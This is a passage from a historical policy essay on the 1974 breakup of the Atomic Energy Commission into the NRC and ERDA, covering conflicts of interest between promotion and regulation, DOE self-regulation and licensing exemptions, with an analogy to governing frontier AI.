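# Splitting Nuclear Regulation from Weapons Work: The 1974 Breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission and Its Relevance to Frontier AI

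## The Atomic Energy Commission and its three jobs

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the United States' nuclear weapons work from 1947 to January 1975. From 1954 it also had to promote civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. Regulation went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), while weapons work and energy research stayed together in a second new agency, which became part of the Department of Energy (DOE) three years later.

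### From the Army to a civilian commission

During the Second World War, the US Army ran the Manhattan Project, the secret program that built the first atomic bombs. The War Department began planning for the postwar years in 1944, and its plan reached Congress in the fall of 1945 as the May-Johnson bill. The bill implied military control of atomic energy, according to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history of early nuclear regulation. Its backers wanted a quick vote, but atomic scientists wanted long public hearings. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the League of Women Voters and the Farm Bureau among the groups that sided with the scientists. The Senate set up a special committee under Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, and the committee wrote a different bill, which President Truman signed on August 1, 1946.

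The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put five civilian commissioners in charge of the commission, each appointed by the president with the Senate's consent and barred from any other job. The armed forces still kept a good deal of influence. A military officer had to head the commission's Division of Military Application. A Military Liaison Committee from the War and Navy Departments had a right to full information on anything it thought relevant to weapons, and if it objected to a decision, either department's secretary could take the objection to the president. Civilians at first had custody of the finished bombs, but from the Eisenhower years onward the military held nearly all of them, though it still needed presidential authority to use them, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* from The President and the Bomb.

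The civilian commission owned all fissionable material in the country (plutonium and enriched uranium) and every plant able to make enough of it for a bomb in a reasonable time. A company that lawfully made some in its own research would receive compensation but not ownership. Mazuzan and Walker note the irony that some of the most conservative members of Congress championed this government monopoly.

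The commission took over from the Army at the end of December 1946 and kept the Army's practice of hiring contractors. Union Carbide ran the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, and the University of California ran the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. From the start, the AEC was an owner and a customer, and the contractors' staff did most of the work.

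### The 1954 Act

The monopoly lasted eight years. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (Walker, 2000), the push to end it had little to do with any shortage of electricity. Officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would develop civilian nuclear power first, and they wanted to show that the atom had peaceful uses. By 1953, one commissioner, Thomas Murray, was warning of a "nuclear power race."

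In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, the U.S. Congress opened technical information to industry and let licensed private firms own reactors. The government kept title to all plutonium and enriched uranium, including reactor fuel, on the ground that the national defense required it. Congress did not repeal that finding until August 1964.

The Act's statement of purpose joins the two new civilian jobs in a single clause, which calls for a program "to encourage widespread participation" in the peaceful use of atomic energy, as far as national defense and public health and safety allow. The opening section makes defense the "paramount objective". Congress put all three jobs under the same five commissioners. The commission had a Division of Military Application, at least one division for civilian uses, and an Inspection Division to check whether contractors, licence holders and the commission's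 own employees were obeying the rules.

### Weapons, promotion, regulation

Weapons work was the AEC's largest and oldest job. After Truman decided in 1950 to develop the hydrogen bomb, the AEC built a huge reactor complex on the Savannah River in South Carolina. By 1953 its contractor there, Du Pont, was making plutonium and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen used in thermonuclear warheads.

Promotion means government work to develop a technology and spread its use. In January 1955 the AEC announced a "power demonstration reactor program" for utilities willing to build nuclear plants. The commission would do research for the utilities in its own laboratories, pay for some of the research they did themselves, and lend them fuel free of charge for seven years. The utilities would pay for construction. By August five companies or groups of companies had announced plants, three of them under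 the program, which was more than the AEC had expected.

The Act regulated mainly through licensing, which forbids an activity until a regulator approves it and sets the conditions. Reactors needed approval twice. A company first applied for a construction permit, which the AEC could grant while safety questions were still open, so long as it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run at that site without undue risk. Once the plant was built, the company needed a licence to load fuel and start it. The AEC's regulatory staff and a panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed each application, and the commissioners made the final decision.

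An early application strained this arrangement. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison asked to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to make more fuel than it burns, on Lake Erie within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Engineers had far less experience with breeders than with ordinary water-cooled reactors. The outside experts told the commission privately that there was too little information to say the reactor could run there without endangering the public. In June, while the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a congressional committee that he had accepted an invitation to the groundbreaking. The governor of Michigan asked for the experts' report, but the AEC refused.

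On August 2 the commissioners voted three to one to grant the permit, adding the word "conditional" to it. Harold Vance, who voted for it, conceded that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit before it was satisfied on safety, but he said that waiting "might delay a very important program."

Walker thinks promotion outweighed regulation in this case. In his view, AEC officials found it easier to assume that safety problems would be solved than to assume that reactors would be built. He was the NRC's historian when he wrote this, and the NRC owes its existence to that criticism, so the AEC's side should be heard too. The company had promised to run tests on the experts' questions, and it still needed an operating licence. Nobody in 1956 could have settled every question about a breeder on paper, which was why licensing had two steps. Walker grants that the AEC took safety seriously but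 argues that promotion felt more urgent, and Vance's remark supports him. The reactor was built, and in October 1966 part of its fuel melted, without serious harm outside the plant.

The quarrel also led to an early congressional study of whether separate agencies should promote and regulate atomic energy. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, assigned the study to his staff. They advised against a split for the time being, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Congress took a smaller step in 1957, requiring public hearings on reactor applications and publication of the experts' reports.

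### Why one plant can fuel both reactors and bombs

Natural uranium is mainly two isotopes, forms of the same element that differ slightly in weight. About 0.7 percent is uranium 235, which readily sustains a chain reaction. Almost all the rest is the heavier uranium 238, which does not. Enrichment raises the share of uranium 235.

The AEC enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion. As Mazuzan and Walker describe it, workers turned the uranium into a gas and forced it through thin, porous barriers. Molecules carrying the lighter isotope move faster and so pass through a little more often, which leaves the gas on the far side very slightly richer in that isotope. Each pass makes so little difference that a plant needs hundreds of stages in a row.

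How far the operator takes the process decides what the product is good for:

| Share of uranium 235 | Typical use |
|---|---|
| 0.7 percent | Natural uranium |
| 3 to 5 percent | Fuel for most power reactors |
| 20 percent and above | "Highly enriched" uranium, which gets much stricter protection |
| About 90 percent | Nuclear weapons |

Enriching uranium to the 4 percent used in power-plant fuel takes most of the effort needed to reach the 90 percent used in a bomb. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium 235. A plant has to remove roughly 825 of the heavier atoms to reach 4 percent, but only about 167 more to reach 90 percent. The separative work unit, the industry's measure of effort, gives a similar result. Making one kilogram of 90 percent uranium from natural uranium takes about 193 units if the discarded material still holds 0.3 percent uranium 235. About 143 of those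 units, close to three quarters, go into reaching 4 percent.

Congress could assign the AEC's civilian and military jobs to different agencies, but it could not separate the equipment and materials as cleanly. All the AEC's diffusion plants began as part of the weapons program. The Manhattan Project built the first at Oak Ridge, and the AEC expanded it and later added plants at Paducah, Kentucky, and Portsmouth, Ohio. These plants went on to enrich fuel for the power industry. Power reactors also produce bomb material, because any reactor running on uranium turns some of its uranium 238 into plutonium.

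### The vocabulary of control

Nuclear law therefore starts with the material. It defines *special nuclear material* as plutonium, uranium enriched in the isotopes 233 or 235, and any other material the regulator adds to the list. The definition sets no minimum enrichment, so it covers reactor fuel enriched to 4 percent as well as bomb uranium, although the rules for guarding them differ. Unenriched mined uranium is "source material", a separate and less tightly controlled category.

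*Safeguards* are the accounting and inspection that detect the loss or diversion of such material. An operator measures what comes in, what goes out and what is on hand, and must explain any discrepancy. The word had an older, looser meaning, protection against accidents, which is why it appears in the name of the reactor experts' committee.

Information has its own category, *restricted data*, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on the production of special nuclear material, and on the use of that material to produce energy. Such information is secret from the moment it exists, whoever comes up with it, until the government declassifies it. Most other secret information becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it. The last of the three kinds of data matters most for civilian power because, on its face, it includes the physics of an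 ordinary nuclear power station. A commercial industry could grow only as fast as the AEC declassified data or cleared people to see it.

Under *external regulation*, a body that does not run a facility sets and enforces its safety rules. Under *self-regulation*, an agency does this for its own facilities and contractors, with no outside licence. The AEC regulated utilities externally and itself internally, and both practices have a basis in the statutes. The 1946 Act required the commission's production contracts to make contractors follow its safety rules and allow frequent inspections by commission employees. The 1954 Act places licensing duties on any "person", which it defines to include companies, states, foreign governments and every federal agency "other than the Commission". The NRC's April 2025 compilation of the amended Act still has those words. The AEC was thus the owner, customer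 and safety inspector of the reactors Du Pont ran on the Savannah River. The question of which government facilities needed an outside licence after the breakup is more complicated.

### The successor agencies

President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974, after years of complaints that the AEC could not credibly police an industry it was promoting. The AEC's regulatory work passed to the NRC, which opened on January 19, 1975, and still exists (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The organization responsible for the AEC's other work has been renamed and reorganized several times.

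| From | Civilian regulation | Weapons work |
|---|---|---|
| January 1947 | AEC (reactor licensing from 1954) | AEC |
| January 19, 1975 | NRC | Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) |
| October 1, 1977 | NRC | DOE, which absorbed ERDA |
| 1999 law | NRC | National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), inside DOE |

ERDA was much the larger of the AEC's two successors. A U.S. Congress committee report on the reorganization bill describes it as an independent agency formed from the AEC's "extensive technical staff and national laboratories" and research programs from other parts of the government. When DOE absorbed ERDA, the weapons program moved into a cabinet department that also managed energy conservation and sold federal electric power, according to the department's own history. The NNSA, a semi-autonomous part of DOE, now runs nuclear weapons, nonproliferation and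 naval propulsion work.

Congress split the AEC in two. One part regulated civilian uses, and the other both built weapons and developed new energy technology.

### The question for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Being general-purpose makes them comparable to uranium enrichment, since the same model can help a company find flaws in its own software and help an intelligence agency break into someone else's. The US government invented its nuclear technology and at first owned all of it, whereas private companies build frontier models and sell access to civilian and military customers. In both cases, though, the government wants the technology for national security and also has reasons to restrain it. This raises the question of whether the body that restrains a technology should be separate from the bodies that build it for national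 security.

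## The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974: why Congress broke up the commission

After the quarrel over the Detroit breeder, Congress left promotion and regulation with the same five commissioners, and the AEC tried to separate the two jobs inside the agency. In 1961 it moved the regulatory staff from the general manager, who ran the laboratories, the weapons plants and the reactor program, to a new Director of Regulation who reported directly to the commissioners. According to *The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (Gross, 1976), a law-journal note on the breakup, critics granted that this was a real separation but objected that the commissioners still had the final say on both developing reactors and licensing them.

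The regulatory side was also small. *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), the Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill, calls the regulators "weak and undernourished". According to the report, the AEC had $9 million for regulating nuclear power in fiscal year 1969, under 4 percent of its combined budget for regulating and developing civilian reactors. By 1974 the regulators had $54 million, or 14 percent, but the number of plants running, under construction or planned had grown from 104 to 247.

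### How the AEC lost its standing

The first big public fight was over radiation. At the end of the 1960s, AEC rules allowed nuclear activities to expose the population to an average dose of 170 millirem a year. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at the AEC's own weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, calculated that if every American received that dose, about 17,000 more people would get cancer each year. AEC officials replied that nobody would receive anything like that dose, since power plants released only a small fraction of what the rules allowed. This was true, but it raised the question of why the limit was so high. Minnesota tried to impose much stricter limits on a plant near Minneapolis, but the federal courts ruled that only the AEC could set such limits.

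In June 1971 the AEC proposed that new plants keep their neighbors' exposure to about 1 percent of the existing limit for an individual. After two years of disputing its critics' calculations, the agency had come fairly close to their position on how much exposure to allow. In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee estimated fewer deaths than Gofman and Tamplin had come to predict, but it agreed that the population limit was unnecessarily high.

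In July 1971 the AEC lost a court case over its narrow reading of the National Environmental Policy Act. The act, in force since January 1970, required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions before making them. Under the AEC's rules, licensing boards did not have to consider non-radiological effects, such as hot water discharged into a river, unless somebody at the hearing raised them. The AEC would accept other agencies' certificates on water quality without weighing the damage itself. It also put off applying the new rules to hearings already under way, and did not plan to reconsider plants that already had construction permits.

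Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland, sued, and a federal appeals court rejected all four of the AEC's positions. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the AEC's "crabbed interpretation" of the law made a mockery of it. Licensing slowed badly while the AEC rewrote its procedures. Its new chairman, James Schlesinger, chose not to appeal. That autumn he told the industry that the AEC would act as a referee and no longer fight the industry's battles. According to *A History of the Energy Research and Development Administration* (Buck, 1982), the ruling also required the AEC to write an impact statement for its main breeder reactor project. The draft ran to 4,500 pages, and the AEC left it for its successor to finish.

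Calvert Cliffs is weaker evidence against the AEC's double role than the dispute over emergency core cooling that followed it. Many agencies with nothing to promote also resented the environmental law and lost lawsuits over it.

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt unless an emergency system floods the core quickly. In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small mock-up, and most of the emergency water ran out through the simulated break without reaching the heated section. The mock-up differed from a real reactor in important ways, so the result did not prove that real systems would fail, but it undermined the calculations the AEC was relying on to say they would work. The AEC issued interim rules for these systems in June 1971 and opened hearings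 on them in January 1972.

The hearings lasted until July 1973 and filled more than 22,000 pages. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a Boston-area group of academics and others, did most of the questioning for the environmental side. Under its questioning, experts from the AEC's own laboratories said that they doubted the rules and that their doubts had not got far. Part of the trouble was that the AEC division that developed reactors also paid for safety research, and its director cared much more about the breeder than about the water-cooled plants that utilities were then building. In May 1973 Dixy Lee Ray, who had succeeded Schlesinger, moved safety research into a separate division, and the reactor division's director resigned. The final rules, which the AEC issued that December, were somewhat stricter than the interim ones.

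After the 1961 separation, the regulators had their own director but still depended on the developers' research for much of the evidence they needed to judge a reactor. Even after Ray's change, the office managing this research stayed on the development side of the agency.

Citizens who opposed plants at licensing hearings similarly complained that the industry had "captured" its regulator. According to Gross, AEC staff had usually spent about a year reviewing a utility's application and settling problems with the company before any public hearing. By then the staff was in effect defending the application, and the AEC rarely refused one.

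### The White House wanted an energy agency

President Nixon's first plan to reorganize energy policy had little to do with these complaints. In 1971 he proposed a Department of Natural Resources, which would set policy and funding for the AEC's civilian research. The AEC would otherwise have continued to both promote and license reactors. Congress held hearings on the plan but did not enact it.

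By June 1973 fuel was short, and Nixon wanted to increase spending on energy research to $10 billion over five years. He now proposed to merge the AEC's laboratories with the Interior Department's coal research in a new agency, ERDA, and to move licensing to a separate Nuclear Energy Commission. The Senate committee attributed the change partly to the new importance of energy research and partly to a wish to make the best use of the AEC's resources, which included by far the largest group of government scientists and engineers who could do this work. But a reactor-licensing office fit poorly in an agency responsible for coal, solar and nuclear power, so licensing had to go elsewhere.

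Arab oil producers announced their embargo in October 1973. On November 7 Nixon asked Congress in a televised address to take up the research agency by itself, ahead of a more controversial new department. His officials testified that tying the two together could delay both.

When the bill reached President Ford for signature a year later, his budget office still listed consolidating energy research as its first purpose. Separating promotion from safety regulation came second, as "a reform long sought by many groups", according to the office's memorandum in the White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974). The AEC itself recommended that Ford sign.

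The loss of trust was a real reason for the breakup. Complaints about the AEC's two roles went back to the 1950s, but for most of that time they had not been enough to break it up. The energy crisis gave the White House a reason to put political effort into a reorganization, and the complaints determined where the agency was split.

### What the House and the Senate wanted

Representative Chet Holifield of California, who chaired the committee that handled government reorganization, sponsored the House bill, H.R. 11510. He had been one of nuclear power's strongest supporters in Congress since the 1940s, which made it hard to call the bill an attack on the industry. The House passed the bill 355 to 25 on December 19, 1973, only weeks after Nixon's broadcast (Voteview, *Key Vote 93rd Congress > House > Vote 525*).

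The Senate took longer over its companion bill, S. 2744, which also began as the administration's text. The Committee on Government Operations heard witnesses on seven days between December 1973 and March 1974. Environmental groups told the senators they feared that former AEC staff would run ERDA for the benefit of nuclear power, and that the regulator would be too weak. The committee agreed with much of this. It pointed out that the administration's bill would simply have renamed the AEC and kept its regulatory staff as it was.

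The senators also considered how much the industry was expected to grow. The AEC expected the country's 43 reactors to become 1,000 by 2000 and to supply 60 percent of its electricity. An internal AEC study had recently found the protection of bomb-usable material in private hands "entirely inadequate", partly because guarding it had never received as much attention as reactor safety. The committee therefore made protecting this material the job of a director equal in rank to the one responsible for reactors. It approved its version of the bill by ten votes to none.

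A House-Senate conference reported an agreed text on October 8, 1974. The heading of its report, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), still describes the House bill as one to create "a Nuclear Energy Commission". The senators got most of the regulatory structure they had asked for but lost several provisions that would have helped outsiders challenge the industry.

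| Question | White House bill | Senate committee's version | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the regulator | Nuclear Energy Commission | Nuclear Safety and Licensing Commission | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Sitting AEC commissioners | Move across without a new Senate vote | Need Senate confirmation | Need Senate confirmation |
| Top staff | One Director of Regulation | Three equal directors for reactors, materials and research | Three directors, plus an executive director who may not block their access to the commissioners |
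| Safety research | ERDA or contractors do it | The regulator has its own research office | The regulator has its own research office |
| Technical studies for citizen groups | No provision | The regulator must supply them on reasonable request | No provision |
| Failing to report a dangerous defect | No provision | Civil and criminal penalties for officers and employees | Civil penalty for directors and responsible officers |
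| Guaranteed money for non-nuclear energy | No provision | At least 7 percent for each civilian program, unless Congress set another policy | No provision |

The research office mattered most because it let the regulator commission its own experiments, which addressed the problem that the core-cooling hearings had exposed. The laboratories still belonged to ERDA, but the U.S. Congress' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) requires ERDA to do research the regulator asks for, at the regulator's expense, and to give the regulator's staff access to the facilities.

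The drafting was hurried at the end. One section of the signed law requires an audit of the "Nuclear Safety and Licensing Commission" and two offices, all under names that Congress had already changed elsewhere in the bill. Congress also gave the new regulator, the NRC, a job that looks a little like promotion. The NRC had to survey the country for sites where utilities could cluster reactors and fuel plants, and it could adopt policies encouraging companies to build there.

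### One cut, between regulation and everything else

In section 2(c), Congress justified the breakup by finding it in the public interest that the AEC's licensing and related regulatory functions "be separated from the performance of the other functions of the Commission". The finding does not distinguish among those other functions. They included promoting nuclear power, which people had complained about for years, but also making nuclear weapons, running the national laboratories and enriching uranium.

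Section 201 of the act moved licensing and related regulation to the NRC, and Section 104 moved all the AEC's remaining functions to the head of ERDA. To remove any doubt about the military functions, Congress explicitly assigned ERDA the Division of Military Application and the Division of Naval Reactors, which designed the reactors for the Navy's submarines and ships. An active-duty general or admiral would run the Division of Military Application, much as before.

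The Act separated regulation from everything else the AEC did, and it kept weapons work together with civilian energy research. It did not separate civilian from military nuclear work, or promotion from weapons, although people often say it did. The AEC oversaw both the weapons designers at Los Alamos and the breeder project until the Act took effect, and ERDA oversaw both afterward.

Of the AEC's employees, 6,320 went to ERDA and 1,970 to the NRC. The division was even more lopsided with contractors included. The Senate committee counted about 85,000 contractor employees in the AEC's laboratories and plants, and all of them went with the facilities to ERDA. The budget office estimated that ERDA would have $4.2 billion for fiscal year 1975 and the NRC about $140 million. The NRC's amount was still a large increase for the regulators, mainly because their budget now covered safety research.

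ERDA's biggest single program was military. Of the AEC money due to go to ERDA, the Senate committee's table shows $1,542 million for weapons development and production and $1,453 million for civilian energy. The senators worried that nuclear power would crowd out solar and coal inside ERDA, but they left defense out of the calculation when they wrote their 7 percent guarantee.

There were practical reasons for keeping the military and civilian work together. The same enrichment plants served both, and the weapons laboratories employed scientists whom the White House wanted working on energy. There was also little public pressure to separate them. The fights of the previous five years had been about power stations. The law gave neighbors a licensing hearing on those, but not on weapons facilities such as the plutonium plant at Savannah River.

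The Act therefore left the military side much as it was. Congress specified that the sections on the NRC's offices did not limit ERDA's responsibility for safety and security at its own facilities. ERDA continued the AEC's practice of regulating itself, except at a short list of reactors and waste stores that the NRC would license under section 202. The AEC's critics had objected to an agency judging the safety of an industry it wanted to see grow. Congress did not address the sharper conflict of interest at the weapons plants, where the agency judged the safety of its own operations.

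The combination has lasted. According to Eric Boyle, the U.S. Department of Energy's chief historian, over two-thirds of the department's budget in recent years has gone to the legacy of nuclear weapons development, including looking after the stockpile, research and cleaning up old sites (U.S. Department of Energy, 2025).

### The review of moving weapons to the Defense Department

Congress left open whether ERDA should keep its military work. Section 307(b) of the Act gave the head of ERDA one year to review, with the Secretary of Defense, the "desirability and feasibility" of transferring that work and ERDA's control of restricted data to the Defense Department or other agencies. Buck notes that the review also covered naval reactors, nuclear power for spacecraft and the production of special nuclear material. She reads the review as a sign that Congress was still uneasy about civilian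 control of military nuclear work, a dispute that went back to the May-Johnson bill of 1945.

The main argument for moving the weapons program to the Defense Department was that the military would then have to pay for its own warheads. The armed forces said what warheads they needed, and a civilian agency built them out of its own budget, so a general choosing between a new warhead and more aircraft did not have to give up any aircraft to get the warhead. The move would also have let ERDA concentrate on energy, with no weapons program competing for the administrator's attention.

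Moving the weapons program to the military would have gone against the principle, set in 1946, that civilians outside the armed forces should control the making of nuclear weapons. In January 1976, Robert Seamans, ERDA's first administrator, concluded that dividing management and funding between agencies would damage the program, and he recommended keeping it in ERDA. He also thought the weapons laboratories could do valuable research on non-nuclear energy, which a transfer would have put at risk.

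Seamans made some concessions to supporters of a transfer. The weapons program would have its own budget, separate from the energy programs, and the assistant administrator for national security would ensure that it had priority in using the laboratories and production plants. Seamans had a stake in the outcome, since a transfer would have taken away his largest program. But he had also been Secretary of the Air Force and knew the Defense Department from the inside, so loyalty to the old AEC does little to explain his position.

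Weapons work stayed in ERDA and moved into DOE with the rest of the agency in 1977. Under both options in the review, whoever ran the weapons plants would also have regulated them. Moving the plants to the Defense Department would have separated weapons from civilian energy without giving the plants an outside safety regulator.

### Three Mile Island

The new regulator faced its first serious test on March 28, 1979, at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained from one of the reactors. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, which had started as designed. A large part of the core melted, though very little radiation escaped. NRC chairman Joseph Hendrie afterward compared the agency's leaders to "blind men stumbling around in the dark", according to The Wilson Quarterly (1985).

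President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. It reported in October 1979 that preventing another accident like Three Mile Island would take fundamental changes in the NRC's organization and practices, and above all in its attitudes. The NRC had come to assume that plants were safe enough. It put more effort into licensing new reactors than into monitoring the ones already running, and more into equipment than into the people operating it. It had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, the subject of the 1972 and 1973 hearings, and had neglected small leaks, which were more likely.

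In September 1977 a valve had stuck open in the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake, but they recovered before any damage was done. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC made sure that operators at similar plants heard about the incident.

Kemeny's commission also addressed the 1974 split. It found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook had survived in the NRC, and that the regulators had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. This is not very surprising, given that nearly two thousand people had moved from the AEC to the NRC, keeping their procedures and professional friendships, and that the NRC's first chairman, William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner. The AEC had issued the construction permit for the damaged reactor in 1969, and the NRC had licensed it to run in 1978.

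The finding is evidence that separating the agencies was not enough. It does not show that the separation was a mistake, and Kemeny's commission did not suggest recombining promotion and regulation. The commission wanted a regulator with a clearer safety mission, run by a single administrator instead of five commissioners. Carter kept the five commissioners and gave the chairman more power.

Wellock and Boyle end their history in the early 1980s, by which time the NRC and DOE, the agencies that came out of the breakup, had both survived efforts to dismantle them. Ronald Reagan had campaigned on abolishing DOE, and in 1982 his administration proposed moving most of it, including the weapons program, to the Commerce Department, but Congress did not adopt the proposal.

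### Does a safety-only regulator strangle the technology?

Some supporters of nuclear power think Congress misdiagnosed the problem in 1974. Devanney, an engineer who writes on nuclear costs, argues that the AEC's "conflict of interest" was a strength, because an agency responsible for both the harm and the good a technology does has a reason to balance them correctly. In his view, an agency that is responsible only for harm and has the final say on what anyone may build will keep asking for more safety, because it loses nothing when power stations never open. He recalls that when he asked Indonesian regulators to compare the dangers of nuclear power with those of coal, one answered, "My job is to make nuclear power as safe as possible."

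Devanney's main comparison is France. During the 1970s the French safety service was a small office in the Ministry of Industry, and the state utility, Électricité de France, more or less set its own standards. France built most of its nuclear fleet under this arrangement and made its regulator fully independent only in 2006, long after nuclear power had displaced most fossil fuel from its electricity supply. By Devanney's account, the French plants have harmed no member of the public. He says the same of the AEC's plants of the late 1960s, which produced some of the cheapest electricity ever generated. He concludes that the Americans, the French and the Japanese all "had it right the first time".

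This argument is partly persuasive. Newspapers blame a regulator for an accident, but hardly anyone blames it for the extra illness caused by a coal plant that stayed open because a reactor was late. The AEC forecast 1,000 American reactors by 2000, but there were 104. France's record since 2006 also fits his account. The only new reactor it built in that period, at Flamanville in Normandy, took seventeen years.

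The comparison is not enough to support his argument, because the two countries differed in many ways besides where the regulator sat. France had one state-owned utility building series of nearly identical reactors with government credit. The United States had dozens of utilities ordering different designs from several manufacturers, and borrowing at high interest rates in the 1970s just as growth in electricity demand slowed. American projects were also running late while the AEC was still in charge. Gross cites a government survey of 28 plants due to open in 1973, which attributed a total of 84 months of delay to poor labor productivity, 68 to late equipment and 9 to legal challenges. The survey is not conclusive, because some of the poor productivity may have come from builders redoing work to meet new rules, although those rules would have been the AEC's.

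Japan is the strongest counterexample to Devanney's argument. Its regulator sat inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the country built some 60 reactors in an average of less than four years each. The same regulator oversaw Fukushima Daiichi, where a tsunami in March 2011 led to three meltdowns. The plant's owner had seen estimates years earlier that a wave could overtop its defenses, and the regulator had not made it act. A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament blamed collusion among the company, the regulator and the government. Japan then shut down all its reactors, and many have never restarted. Devanney writes that if an agency gives safety too little weight, the public may reject the technology and lose its benefits, which is roughly what happened in Japan under the kind of agency he recommends.

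His objection also conflates two choices that Congress can make separately: whether the regulator should belong to the agency that promotes the technology, and whether the regulator may consider the technology's benefits. Even in 1974 Congress did not want the NRC to ignore the benefits, and it required an annual report on the "benefits, costs, and risks of commercial nuclear power". The law had also never demanded the greatest possible safety, since the licensing standard was reasonable assurance against undue risk. Congress went further in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. It told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the civilian use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society, and it left the NRC independent of DOE.

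## Which government nuclear facilities need a licence

Whether a government plant needs an NRC licence depends on section 202 of the 1974 Act, which lists the exceptions to DOE's self-regulation, and on several sections of the Atomic Energy Act that date from when one agency did everything. The law comes down to four questions:

1. Is the operator a "person"?
2. If so, does it run the facility under contract with DOE and on DOE's behalf?
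3. Is the facility a reactor that the president has authorized for the military?
4. If DOE or its contractor would otherwise be exempt, does section 202 require a licence anyway?

### The exemptions

Under section 101 of the Atomic Energy Act, no "person" may build, own or run a reactor without a licence. Section 11s excludes only the AEC from the definition of a person, and after the breakup no agency exactly matched that wording. The NRC's regulations, as printed in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal rules), exclude both the NRC and DOE, but treat DOE as a person wherever section 202 applies.

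Other agencies have no such general exemption. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, holds NRC licences for its reactors like any private utility. The Armed Forces Radiobiology Research Institute, a military laboratory, also holds an NRC licence for its small research reactor, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance brief *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD* (Ponangi and Lutz, 2025).

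DOE's contractors are exempt under section 110a of the Act. Under that section, nobody needs a licence to process special nuclear material, or to build or operate a facility, "under contract with and for the account of" the commission, and DOE now stands in the commission's place. Ponangi and Lutz describe the contractors as falling outside the definition of a person, like DOE itself. The text of the Act does not quite support this, because the definition in section 11s covers corporations, including companies that run DOE plants.

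The NRC's rule in the eCFR, *Exceptions and exemptions from licensing requirements*, lets a company with a prime contract from DOE go without a licence for a reactor or plant if the work is on a site that the government owns or controls, the work is on nuclear weapons, or the reactor is in a government vehicle or vessel. A companion rule, *Persons using special nuclear material under certain Department of Energy*, exempts the same contractors from the separate licence for holding plutonium or enriched uranium.

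The rule also lets the NRC exempt other contractors case by case, but only if it finds that the contract gives adequate assurance against undue risk to the public. The NRC makes no such finding for a plant on a federal site. Because the rule says "controlled", a site can qualify even if the government does not own the land. Since 2025 DOE has relied on the contractor exemption to approve reactors designed by private companies.

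The Defense Department counts as a "person" under the Atomic Energy Act, so it needs its own exemption from licensing. Section 91b lets the president authorize the department to make or acquire a reactor "for military purposes", and section 110b then exempts the department and its contractors from the licence. The authorization does not cover producing plutonium or enriched uranium, except what the reactor makes incidentally. Between 1957 and 1976 the Army built and ran eight reactors under a joint program with the AEC meant to power remote bases. The AEC reviewed each operator's hazard report internally and gave its approval without any public process.

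The military can also choose to go through the NRC. The Air Force wants a reactor of about 5 megawatts at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska and has decided that it will have an NRC licence. A private developer will own and run the reactor and sell the base its power. Ponangi and Haemer (2026) found no public explanation of this choice, but they point to a 2018 law that called for a pilot project with a "licensed" reactor on a military base. They also argue that selling spare electricity to the public grid does not bring a military reactor under the NRC, because the NRC's authority depends on whether the reactor serves a military purpose, which the military department itself decides.

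### What section 202 takes back

Section 202 overrides the contractor exemption for five kinds of DOE facility, listed in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*:

1. Demonstration breeder reactors cooled by liquid metal, if they supply a utility's grid or are meant to show that such reactors are fit for commercial use.
2. Other demonstration reactors used in either of those ways, except any that existed when the Act took effect in January 1975.
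3. Stores mainly for high-level radioactive waste from activities that the NRC licenses.
4. Stores for DOE's own high-level waste, if somebody has authorized them "for the express purpose of subsequent long-term storage" and they are not part of research and development.
5. Plants that make fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium for licensed commercial reactors under a DOE contract, other than research and test plants. Congress added this category in 1998.

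The section does not override section 110b, so it does not require an NRC licence for a reactor that the president has authorized for the military.

The Senate committee wanted the NRC to "develop early expertise" in new kinds of reactor and other nuclear plant before private companies adopted them, so that licensing would then go faster. It did not give the need to check a department that otherwise polices itself as the reason for the list. The plants on the list resemble ones that a utility might one day want to buy or use. The list leaves out most of the plants that made the plutonium and the warheads, although some of those were among the most dangerous in the country.

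Under the category for waste from licensed activities, DOE can need a licence to store some waste at a site but not other waste there. After the accident at Three Mile Island, DOE took the damaged fuel to its laboratory in Idaho. DOE regulates itself at most of that site and has stored large amounts of its own waste there without an NRC licence. Because the damaged fuel came from a licensed power station, DOE had to apply to the NRC for a licence to store it, which it received in 1999.

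### The Clinch River breeder

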